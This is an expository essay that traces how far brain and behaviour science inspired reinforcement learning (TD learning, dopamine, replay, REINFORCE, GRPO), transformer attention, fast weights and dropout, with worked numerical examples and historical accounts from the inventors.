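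Neuroscientists still haven't confirmed Klopf's hypothesis, though Barto thinks a 2018 experiment on mice makes it more plausible. The hypothesis was loose inspiration, but it led two able people to work on a neglected problem and came with Air Force money, so it may have mattered more than any single finding about animals. By 1991 the control engineers' vocabulary had become dominant. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning as a simple and direct approach to "the adaptive optimal control of nonlinear systems".

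### Dopamine neurons

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells that release a chemical involved in reward. In a 1997 paper in *Science*, Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared such recordings with a TD model. The monkeys received drops of fruit juice, at first without warning and later after a signal. In some trials the experimenters gave the signal but withheld the juice.

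If the juice is worth 1, the signal comes without warning and γ is close to 1, a trained TD learner gives the following errors:

| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Signal that predicts juice | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice after the signal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No clear change |
| No juice after the signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Pause when the juice was due |

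The pause is the most striking result, because the neurons reacted at a moment when nothing happened.

Sutton had set out the algorithm in general form in 1988, nine years before the *Science* paper. In *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) correctly say that the idea began in psychology, machine-learning researchers developed it, and this work then helped neuroscientists understand dopamine. This is also a good example of what Gershman calls convergence. Schultz's team weren't looking for TD errors when they found that the response moves from the reward to the signal, so the match can't just reflect what they hoped to see. But it took theorists who already knew the algorithm to explain what the pattern meant, which fits Gershman's argument about the innocent eye.

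Barto wrote in 2019 that neuroscientists almost universally accepted that dopamine bursts signal errors in predicting reward. The agreement is less complete now. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues reported that dopamine release in mice better fitted a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it.

The dopamine findings mainly reassured AI researchers. Few, if any, widely used algorithms seem to have changed because of them, and later ideas mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. In 2017, DeepMind researchers built systems that predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020, they and neuroscientists at Harvard found that some dopamine neurons in mice respond as if larger rewards were expected and others as if smaller ones were, as such a system would require.

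### Atari games and experience replay

Hassabis and colleagues give a more recent example of brain science shaping reinforcement learning. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score. It used Q-learning, which Chris Watkins had developed in 1989 by combining TD learning with Bellman's framework. The learner estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and its error is r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. DQN computed these estimates with a convolutional network. The 2015 version reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

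Successive frames of a game look much alike, and a network that learns from them in order tends to become unstable. DQN therefore stored its experience from up to a million recent frames and trained on small random samples of it, a method called experience replay. On the game Breakout, DQN scored about 317 with replay and about 10 without it.

Hassabis and colleagues write that replay was "directly inspired" by theories of how the brain's memory systems interact. In the best-known of these theories, the hippocampus stores an event after one exposure and then replays it during rest, so that the cortex can learn slowly without overwriting existing knowledge. Experimenters have seen something like this in rats, whose cells fire in sequence during a run through a maze and then in the same sequence during rest.

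But Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already published experience replay in 1992, in research on robot learning. Lin's reasons for using it were practical. A robot's experience is too hard to obtain to use only once, and a neural network forgets what it hasn't seen for a while. Neuroscientists had reported by 1989 that the cells a rat uses while exploring become more active in its later sleep, but the theory that DeepMind's researchers cite did not appear until 1995. The researchers who proposed it were trying to explain how brains avoid the forgetting that connectionists had found in artificial networks.

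DeepMind's first DQN paper, in 2013, cites Lin for replay. The 2015 version in *Nature* describes the mechanism as biologically inspired and cites research on the hippocampus alongside Lin. Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus, co-wrote the second paper but not the first.

DQN's replay mechanism therefore came from Lin. Knowing that brains replay events may have made DeepMind's researchers more confident in it, which would count as validation in Hassabis and colleagues' sense. Lin's program replayed each episode backwards, so that a reward quickly affected the estimated value of the steps that had led to it. Neuroscientists did not report until 2006 that resting rats also replay a run in reverse.

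Hassabis and colleagues also compare the hippocampus with a refinement of DQN that favours events with large TD errors, whether or not they brought a reward. They wrongly say that the refinement, like the hippocampus, favours highly rewarding events. The refinement's closest precedent was prioritised sweeping, a planning method from 1993.

### Policy gradients

Most of the published methods for training language models by reinforcement learning do not choose actions from a table or network of values, as DQN does. They adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose a model with weights θ gives answer a with probability π(a) and receives a reward R(a). Its average reward is Σπ(a)R(a). Since the slope of π equals π times the slope of ln π, the slope of the average reward is

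Σπ(a) R(a) ∂ln π(a)/∂θ.

This is itself an average over the model's own answers, so a developer can estimate it by sampling some. The update for each sampled answer is

Δθ = η (R − b) ∂ln π(a)/∂θ.

The baseline b is an estimate of the usual reward. Subtracting it leaves the average slope unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, but makes the estimate of the slope much less noisy. For a language model, ln π(a) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words in the answer. If R − b were always 1, the model would be training on its own text as if it were pretraining data. The reward determines which answers the model learns to imitate and which it learns to avoid.

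Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the well-known backpropagation paper, published this method for neural networks in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Operations researchers had used the same estimate in the 1980s to find how changing a setting would affect a simulated queue. They derived it from mathematics alone, without studying animals.

Williams's own version, however, descends partly from psychology. In the 1950s Robert Bush, a psychologist, and Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, modelled how an animal's choices shift with reward. In their model, if a rat turns left with probability p and finds food there, p rises by a fixed fraction of its distance from 1. With p = 0.6 and a fraction of 0.1, p rises to 0.64. Engineers later studied the same rule in simple devices called learning automata, and Williams showed that it is a special case of REINFORCE. For the baseline, Williams drew on Sutton's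 1984 dissertation, where Sutton compared each reward with a prediction of it.

The later refinements came from optimisation and statistics. A large update can ruin a policy, which then collects useless data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. It simplified an earlier method based on trust regions, which numerical analysts use to limit each step to the area where an approximation is reliable.

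### What language-model training kept

PPO became the usual choice for training language models, including with reward models learned from human comparisons. This version still used TD learning. A second network, often about as large as the language model, estimated V after each word, and the TD errors helped determine which words to credit for the reward.

In February 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed that network to save memory and computing power. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO then divides these scores by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.433, to get about 1.73 and −0.58. Every word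 in an answer gets the same score. Other researchers had already used the average reward of a model's other attempts as a baseline, for example in 2019 for planning delivery routes.

DeepSeek used GRPO for R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. The reward came from simple programs that compared a final answer with the correct one, ran tests on code and checked the format. The model's first-attempt accuracy on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers soon became a standard stage in training models to reason. The largest American companies publish few details of their methods, so the published record mostly covers models with open weights.

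| Part | Where it came from | In GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward makes an action more likely | Thorndike's law of effect | Kept |
| Learning from reward minus expected reward | Psychology and engineering separately | Kept, with the group's average as the expectation |
| Updating a prediction from a later prediction | Animal psychology, Samuel and Bellman | Dropped |
| A large store of old experience | Lin's work on robots | Mostly dropped in favour of fresh answers |
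| Estimating the slope from sampled actions | Operations research and Williams | Central |
| Limiting the size of each change | Numerical optimisation | Kept |

Thorndike's law, the oldest and simplest idea from the study of animals, is thus the part that survives. Klopf and Barto borrowed it from psychology and referred to it by name. But Barto also calls it common sense, and evolution by natural selection works on a similar principle, so engineers would very likely have found it anyway. GRPO leaves out the more distinctive contribution, the idea that a prediction can itself serve as a reward.

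Some problems that animal trainers met also arise in training language models. If all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had a similar problem when he tried to teach a pigeon to bowl, because the bird never swiped at the ball and so never earned a reward. He began to reward anything that slightly resembled a swipe, even a look at the ball, and within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box. Developers of language models more often choose questions that the model already gets right some of the time. They seem to have arrived at this similar solution from the arithmetic of the method rather than from research on animals.

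Thorndike's cats chose among movements they already made by instinct. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning on checkable answers has a similar limit. Given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with rewards, which suggested that training had mainly made good answers more frequent. Researchers at Nvidia replied a month later that much longer training produced solutions the original model never found. On either view, pretraining supplies most of the behaviour that rewards select from.

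TD learning may yet return to language models. In 2025, ByteDance researchers trained the same 32-billion-weight model with and without a value network. It scored about 60% on that mathematics competition with the network and 50% without it, though the two training recipes differed in other ways too. Giving every word the same credit is also cruder when a model works for hours and takes thousands of actions before it gets any reward. Samuel faced this problem of delayed reward in checkers. A good estimate of progress partway through would be more useful in such long tasks than in a short calculation.

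## Attention and the transformer

Nearly all the language models that developers now train with rewards are transformers. The main operation in a transformer is called attention, a term from psychology. According to Zador and colleagues, the brain's attention mechanisms loosely inspired the networks that use this operation. This claim is easier to check than most because we have the inventors' papers and one inventor's later account.

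### Attention in psychology

In 1890 William James wrote that everyone knows what attention is, and described it as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it more generally as the flexible control of limited computational resources.

People see fine detail only with the centre of the retina, so they move their eyes several times a second to the places that matter most. Psychologists call this overt attention. Covert attention works without eye movements. In a typical experiment, a person stares at the middle of a screen while a cue shows where a striped pattern will probably flash up. People judge the pattern's angle less accurately when it appears somewhere else. Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to the attended place typically fire 20–30% more.

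*No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) argues that psychologists should stop treating attention as one thing. Psychologists use the word for searching a scene, doing two tasks at once, staying alert and much else, and sometimes for both the effect they want to explain and the explanation. The word has so many meanings that almost any method that weights some inputs more than others will resemble something psychologists call attention. The shared name is therefore weak evidence that machine learning borrowed the idea from psychology.

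### Networks that imitated eye movements

One kind of network did copy a specific finding. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) cites research on how people move their eyes as an inspiration. The network, built at DeepMind, takes a series of glimpses and never processes a whole image at full resolution. Each glimpse is made of several square patches around one point, each twice as wide as the one before. The program shrinks the patches to the same size, so the glimpse is sharp in the middle and blurred towards the edges, like the view from a retina. With three patches of 12 by 12 pixels, a glimpse contains 432 numbers, while the whole image of 60 by 60 pixels has 3,600.

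After each glimpse, the network updates a running summary of what it has seen and chooses where to look next. Backpropagation can't train that choice directly, because the network samples the location from a probability distribution. Mnih and colleagues used Williams's REINFORCE rule instead, with a reward of 1 for naming the object correctly. On handwritten digits placed at random in the image, six glimpses gave an error rate of 1.86%, compared with 2.31% for a small convolutional network.

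The retina-like sensor and the sequence of fixations were borrowed from human vision. They also served the same purpose as attention in people, since the work per glimpse doesn't grow with the size of the image. But transformers don't obviously descend from this design. Lindsay describes a later image-captioning system with two versions. The "hard" version picked one location at a time, much as an eye does. The "soft" version took a weighted average over all locations, and transformers use this kind of attention. The hard version did somewhat better but was more difficult to train.

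### A sentence in one vector

Soft attention became popular through machine translation. In 2014 several groups were building translation systems from two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, or vector, after each word. The first network read the English sentence, and the second had to write the French one using only the first network's final vector, which was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one.

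In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was why such systems did badly on long sentences. One system correctly translated the beginning of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, but by the end it had turned the doctor's status as a health care worker into "his state of health".

Their solution was to keep a vector for every English word. Two recurrent networks read the sentence in opposite directions, so the vector hⱼ for word j reflects the words on both sides of it. Before writing French word i, the system gives every English word a score eᵢⱼ, which a small neural network computes from hⱼ and the current state of the writing network. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the vectors:

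αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The writing network receives a new average cᵢ for each French word. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can train the scoring along with the rest of the system, and nobody has to label which words correspond.

The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 17.8 to 26.8 for systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words. An established system that translated phrase by phrase still scored higher, at 33.3, mostly because the new system couldn't handle rare words. On sentences without unknown words, a version of the new system that trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the established system.

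### Word alignment and Bahdanau's own account

The word "align" in "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" came from statistical translation. Around 1990, researchers at IBM, many of whom had worked on speech recognition, began to learn translation from pairs of sentences that didn't indicate which words matched. Their simplest model keeps a probability t(f|e) that English word e produces French word f. For each French word, it divides the credit among the English words in the sentence, giving word eⱼ the share t(f|eⱼ) / Σₖ t(f|eₖ). It then re-estimates the probabilities from these shares and repeats the process. For example, if the English phrase is "the house", and "house" produces "maison" with probability 0.4 and "the" with probability 0.1, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2.

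The attention weights have this same form, with exp(e) in place of t. The IBM method computes its shares when the French word is already given, to learn a dictionary, whereas Bahdanau and colleagues need the weights before the word exists, to choose it. They say that traditional systems treat the alignment as a hidden variable to infer, and that theirs computes it directly. But they still interpret each weight as the probability that two words correspond, and they check the results as a translation researcher would. For "European Economic Area", the weights ran backwards through the English phrase to give "zone économique européenne". For "the man", the system put weight on both words, which was necessary because "the" becomes "l'" only before certain nouns.

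Bahdanau and colleagues also acknowledge a similar method by Alex Graves, who in 2013 trained a network to produce handwriting from typed text. It slid a soft window along the text as the pen moved, but only forwards, which is too limited for translation between languages with different word orders. Graves later co-wrote the glimpse paper. They cite the handwriting network but not the glimpse paper, and they cite no psychology or neuroscience research on attention.

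Bahdanau described the origin of the idea in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. As an intern in Bengio's laboratory, Bahdanau first imagined two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. This was too hard to build in the remaining weeks, and a simpler version in which both cursors moved in step was inelegant. The next idea was to let the network learn where to put the cursor in the source. Bahdanau recalled that translation exercises from English lessons at school had partly inspired this, because the translator's gaze goes back and forth between the two texts. Bahdanau named the system RNNsearch. The word "attention" came from Bengio, who added it late in the writing. (Bahdanau remembered the addition as part of the conclusion, but the word appears in the paper's description of the writing network.)

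Human behaviour played a part, but Bahdanau drew on a memory of doing homework, not on findings from psychology. This is loose inspiration, and it is doubtful that brain and behaviour science deserves the credit. The cursors, the alignment and the weighted average all came from computing and statistics.

Attention would almost certainly have been invented soon without Bahdanau. In October 2014, a month after the translation paper, researchers at Facebook and DeepMind separately published networks that look up stored items by how well they match a query. The DeepMind paper, on "neural Turing machines", discussed psychologists' research on working memory at some length. If Bahdanau had been slower, brain science might deserve slightly more credit for attention than it does.

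### The transformer's formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the recurrent networks. In their design, which came from Google, each word looks up the other words in its own sentence, an operation called self-attention. The layer starts with one vector per word and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the word is looking for, the key what it can be found by, and the value what it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

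Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. QKᵀ contains the match between every query and every key, which is the sum of the products of their entries. The softmax is the step that Bahdanau and colleagues had used to turn scores into weights. For a word whose query gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three keys, it works like this:

| Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
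| 2 | 7.389 | 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.718 / 11.107 = 0.245 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 / 11.107 = 0.090 |
| Sum | 11.107 | 1 |

If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 30, or about 14.2, with even the worst match contributing something.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of a query and a key are random with variance 1, their match has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64, so matches of around 8 would be typical. Without the division, the scores above would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first weight would be 0.9997. The slope of a weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which would fall from 0.22 to about 0.0003, so training would almost stop.

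Each layer runs eight of these lookups, or heads, in parallel with different matrices. Using a single head lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points. Attention ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each word's vector to mark its position. Position codes learned by the network worked equally well. In a model that writes text, a mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

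### A design for the available chips

Vaswani and colleagues give three reasons for choosing self-attention. They compare the amount of computation per layer, the number of steps that must happen one after another, and the distance a signal has to travel between two words. For a sentence of n words and vectors of length d, ignoring constant factors, with n = 50 and d = 512 as an example:

| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
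|---|---|---|
| Computation | n × d² = 13.1 million | n² × d = 1.3 million |
| Steps in sequence | n = 50 | 1 |
| Longest path between words | n = 50 | 1 |

The second row matters most for hardware. A graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network can't process word 50 until it has finished word 49. A transformer can process all the positions together during training, because the whole text is already known, though it still writes one word at a time. Hardware also determined how the transformer scores its matches. Bahdanau's small scoring network had worked better than plain multiplication for long keys, but chips multiply matrices very fast, so Vaswani and colleagues chose multiplication and divided by √d to make it work better with long keys.

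The smaller transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in 12 hours on eight processors and scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation. A leading recurrent system from Google had scored 24.6 with about seven times as much computation. The larger transformer reached 28.4 after three and a half days of training. Two other groups had recently tried convolutional networks to avoid the bottleneck of sequential processing. Because several groups were looking for a parallel design, some such design would probably have prevailed even without this paper.

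Self-attention's advantage in computation disappears for long texts. At 100,000 words, according to the formulas in the table, it does about 200 times as much work as a recurrent layer, because it compares every word with every other. Self-attention makes use of abundant parallel computation, which makes it close to the opposite of human attention, a way of coping with limited resources.

### How far the brain inspired it

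The best evidence for Zador and colleagues' claim is that Bengio, who signed their paper, also co-wrote the 2014 translation paper and, by Bahdanau's account, chose the word "attention". The claim therefore comes partly from one of the inventors. Lindsay also thinks psychology inspired the spirit of attention in machine learning. "Loosely inspired" seems a fair description of the 2014 system, if it means that someone had human attention in mind and found the analogy encouraging.

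Crediting psychology or neuroscience with the transformer would be too generous. Vaswani and colleagues cite 40 works, none from either field, and their stated reasons for using self-attention all concern computation and training. Lindsay finds that self-attention is less like biological attention than the recurrent version was, partly because the brain relies on recurrence to process sequences. In the recurrent translation system, the state of the network writing the translation determined where to look, somewhat as a person's goals do, but self-attention within a sentence has no obvious psychological equivalent. Lindsay suggests that the closest match may be priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital".

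Zador had already made an exception of transformers on the 2024 panel, and he went further in an interview later that year. In Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, he called them "almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI" and said they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. He attributed their success to how well they suit graphics processors. The 2023 paper had already criticized large language models for not exploiting the potential of recurrence. It is odd, then, that *The brain as a blueprint* counts architectures for attention among the features of biological networks that made deep learning succeed. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, are more accurate in crediting computer scientists' pursuit of more powerful and efficient models.

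### Associative memories and the hippocampus

After 2017 several researchers noticed that transformer attention resembles theories of memory more than theories of attention. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues described a Hopfield network with continuous values and a different energy function. It replaces a cue ξ with an average of the stored patterns xᵢ, weighted by softmax(βxᵢ·ξ). When β = 1/√d, this is the transformer's lookup, with the cue as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. Irie and Gershman therefore describe attention as a single step towards the minimum of such a network's energy.

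The mathematical match between attention and Hopfield networks is exact only for a newer kind of Hopfield network. Hopfield's 1982 network used no softmax and had to settle over many steps. Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov published an intermediate version in 2016, early enough to influence the transformer, but Vaswani and colleagues don't cite it. The resemblance was recognized later and has helped explain why attention can retrieve one item from a great many, since the newer networks can store far more patterns than the old ones.

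James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens compared the transformer with the hippocampus in 2021. They took an existing model of how the hippocampus and nearby areas learn maps, and showed that the model's memory lookup is closely related to attention. They then altered a transformer so that it computed its position codes from an agent's movements instead of using fixed waves. After training, some of its units resembled grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around.

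That result is interesting for neuroscientists, but this resemblance was also found after the transformer was invented, and the transformers in language models don't have the component that produced the grid cells. The result also isn't independent of the Hopfield result, because the hippocampal model already used a Hopfield-type memory. The researchers knew about transformers when they went looking, and Gershman's innocent-eye argument counts against reading much into a match found that way. Other theorists have proposed ways for real cells to compute attention, including one that uses astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that support neurons. These proposals show that a brain could do something similar, but experimenters would still have to find out whether any brain does.

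### Fast weights

A network that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991 has a better claim to have anticipated attention. In it, a "slow" network rewrites the weights of a second, "fast" network as input arrives, even after training, so the fast weights serve as short-term memory. In one version, the slow network produces a key k and a value v at each step and adds their outer product to the fast weights: W ← W + vkᵀ. The system looks up stored information by multiplying W by a query.

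*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that the 1991 system is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to "linear" transformers, a family of more efficient variants that replace the softmax with something simpler. If we remove the softmax, attention becomes Σ vⱼ(kⱼ·q), which equals (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q, and the sum in brackets is the fast weight matrix. The 1991 system isn't equivalent to the standard transformer, which stores every key and value separately and therefore needs more memory as the text grows.

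A small example shows what the softmax and the growing memory are for. Suppose a fast memory stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so W = (5, 7). A query of (1, 0) returns 5. Storing 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes W to (11, 15), and the same query now returns 11 instead of 5. When keys have two components, only two can be entirely separate, and any third will interfere with at least one of them.

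Vaswani and colleagues cite two other papers that Schmidhuber co-wrote but not this work, and there is no sign that they used it. It is therefore a precursor that people recognised afterwards. It does show that AI researchers were able to devise the core operation 26 years before the transformer. Some of its ideas came from brain theory. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea of rapidly changing weights to Christoph von der Malsburg, a theorist of brain function who proposed it in 1981, and the multiplication of paired activities to Hebb. Schmidhuber's addition was a network that learns which keys and values to store.

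Schlag and colleagues reduced the interference by changing how their system writes to memory. Before storing a value v under a key k, the system looks up the value v̄ that k currently returns and adds only the difference: W ← W + β(v − v̄)kᵀ, where the network sets β between 0 and 1. In the example, the key (0.6, 0.8) should return 10 but already returns 8.6, so with β = 1 the system adds 1.4 times the key, and W becomes (5.84, 8.12). That key now returns 10, and (1, 0) returns 5.84 instead of 11.

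Widrow and Hoff used this rule to train the Adaline in 1960, and it now runs inside the network every time the network reads a word. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, a large language model in which three-quarters of the attention layers use a descendant of the rule and the rest use ordinary attention. Irie and Gershman hope that neuroscientists will take an interest in such memories as models of quickly changing synapses.

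## Dropout and other techniques that make training work

Besides attention, the 2017 transformer relied on five techniques that other researchers had developed to get deep networks to train well: dropout, rectified linear units, normalisation layers, residual connections and the Adam optimiser. People who credit neuroscience with progress in AI often mention dropout. Hassabis and colleagues write that the random firing of real neurons motivated it, and The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes it as "mimicking the occasional misfiring of neurons", but dropout's inventors gave different reasons for it at the time.

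### How dropout works

A large network can get nearly all of its training examples right and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. One cause is that a unit may learn to correct the mistakes of a few specific units in a way that helps only on the training examples.

Dropout makes the other units unreliable. For each training example, the program keeps each unit with probability p and otherwise sets its output to zero. Backpropagation runs only through the units that are left, and the next example gets a new random selection. After training, every unit is present, so each unit in the next layer would receive too much input, on average 1/p times what it was used to. The program corrects this by multiplying the outgoing weights by p. (Current software usually divides the outputs by p during training instead, which has the same effect.)

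Suppose two hidden units add +2 and −1 to the sum z of an output unit, which turns z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If p is 0.5, training uses four different networks equally often:

| Units kept | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| Only the first | 2 | 0.881 |
| Only the second | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 1 | 0.731 |

With both units present and their weights halved, z is 0.5 and the probability is 0.622. The ordinary average of the four probabilities is 0.595, but their geometric mean is exactly 0.622 after rescaling so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. One pass through the full network therefore gives the same result as averaging all four in this way.

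A layer of n units contains 2ⁿ of these thinned networks, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 units. Training never reaches most of them, and they can all learn only because they share weights. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, note that the match with the geometric mean is exact for a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks the match is only approximate, but it works well in practice.

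### What it gained

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, tested the method on more tasks. Some of the error rates from the two papers are:

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.6% | about 1.3% | Hinton and colleagues |
| Speech sounds | 22.7% | 19.7% | Hinton and colleagues |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories | 48.6% | 42.4% | Hinton and colleagues |
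| News articles by topic | 31.05% | 29.62% | Hinton and colleagues |
| House numbers | 3.95% | 2.55% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Small pictures in 100 categories | 43.48% | 37.20% | Srivastava and colleagues |

The result for digits also depends on the team's limit on the size of the weights. In a later comparison on digits, adding dropout to this limit lowered the error from 1.35% to 1.05%, so dropout clearly contributed. The 42.4% error on photographs beat the best published result, 45.7%, and AlexNet used dropout when it won the ImageNet contest later in 2012.

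Dropout let researchers train networks that were much too large for their data. One had more than 65 million weights and learned from only 60,000 digits, yet it misread just 0.95% of the test set. Srivastava and colleagues also varied the number of training digits and found that dropout didn't help with 100 or 500, because the network could memorise those despite the noise dropout added. The benefit grew with more data and then began to shrink, since a network with enough examples hardly overfits.

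### Sex, bank tellers and misfiring neurons

Hinton and colleagues present dropout mainly as an efficient way to average many models. They call it an extreme form of bagging, a statistical method that trains many models on different random selections of the data and combines their predictions. Biology comes up only in the last paragraph, which discusses an evolutionary theory that sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work well only together, and so favours genes that are useful in many combinations. Hassabis and colleagues cite this paper when they say that dropout was motivated by neurons that misfire or fire at random, but its main text never mentions such neurons.

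"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" (2014) moved the theory about the role of sex in evolution up to a section on motivation. The same section argues that ten conspiracies of five people each will probably cause more trouble than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

Hinton gave the fullest account of where dropout came from in a 2016 answer on Reddit, which a Korean blog post, *제프리 힌튼* (2016), reproduces. In about 2004 Radford Neal, a statistician, suggested to Hinton that the brain might be so big because it learns a large collection of models. Hinton thought this would waste hardware, then realised that each model could be a different subset of the active neurons, which might also explain why random firing is useful. Soon afterwards he asked a bank teller why the staff kept changing. The teller didn't know, but Hinton guessed that the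 bank moved them around to prevent fraud, which would take cooperation between employees. He reasoned that randomly removing neurons should prevent conspiracies among them in the same way.

Hinton made a rough attempt in 2004, but it worked no better than penalising large weights, and he forgot about it. In 2011 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou gave a talk in Toronto on the theory about sex and genes, which he had helped to develop. Hinton recognised the same abstract idea and tried again, this time with graduate students.

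Later remarks are closer to the popular version. Hinton told Clark (2017), in *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, that neurons might fire in discrete spikes to add noise and so avoid overfitting, "but we don't know". In MIT CBMM's 2023 *CBMM10 Panel*, he said that dropout came from thinking about how neurons occasionally fail to spike when they should. The 2016 account deserves more weight than this one sentence, because it is detailed and agrees with what the team had published in 2012 and 2014. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Hinton was thinking about random firing in 2004, but he was then using the idea of many models to explain the noise rather than getting the idea from it.

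The details of dropout don't match the misfiring of real neurons very well either. Real neurons stay noisy after an animal has learned something, while dropout normally stops when training ends. A likeness to the brain also appealed to later researchers. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (2015) compares unreliable synapses with DropConnect, a 2013 variant of dropout that removes connections instead of units.

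The brain therefore inspired dropout only loosely, about as much as banks and evolution did. The idea that makes dropout work, averaging over many models, came from statistics.

Something like dropout would very probably have appeared without any of these analogies. In 2008, researchers in Montreal were already deleting inputs at random to train networks to restore damaged data. Frazier-Logue and Hanson (2018), in *Dropout is a special case of the stochastic delta rule*, argue that Hanson had published a more general method, adding noise to the weights, in 1990. Hanson did appeal to the brain, pointing out that a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. So noise in training has one real link to physiology, but Hinton and colleagues don't cite Hanson's work in their 2012 paper.

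### Why language models mostly stopped using it

The smaller of the two 2017 transformers dropped 10% of its units during training and did noticeably worse at translation without dropout. It went through its training sentences many times, so it could overfit. A large language model usually sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, and Srivastava and colleagues had found that dropout helps less in this situation.

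In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) pretrained three models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights, with and without dropout. The models without it predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also hurt performance. GPT-2 and other well-known models from 2018 to 2020 dropped 10% of their units during training, but the developers of recent open models such as Meta's LLaMA don't report using dropout. The experiments covered only small models, though larger collections of text seem unlikely to make overfitting worse.

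*Don't Drop Dropout* (September 2026) also says that developers have "largely abandoned" dropout as models have grown. Despite its title, the paper studies a different technique, which skips whole layers at random and could produce models that can also run with fewer layers. Ordinary dropout is still common when developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset. They might also use it in pretraining again if they run short of new text, since a 2023 study found that it helps when a model is trained on the same text repeatedly.

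### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: f(x) = max(0, x). Most earlier networks used S-shaped functions, which flatten out at both ends. The usual one, the logistic function, has a slope of at most 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers the signal has shrunk by a factor of about a million, unless large weights make up for it. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs. The AlexNet paper reported that a small network with ReLUs learned about six times as fast as one with an S-shaped function.

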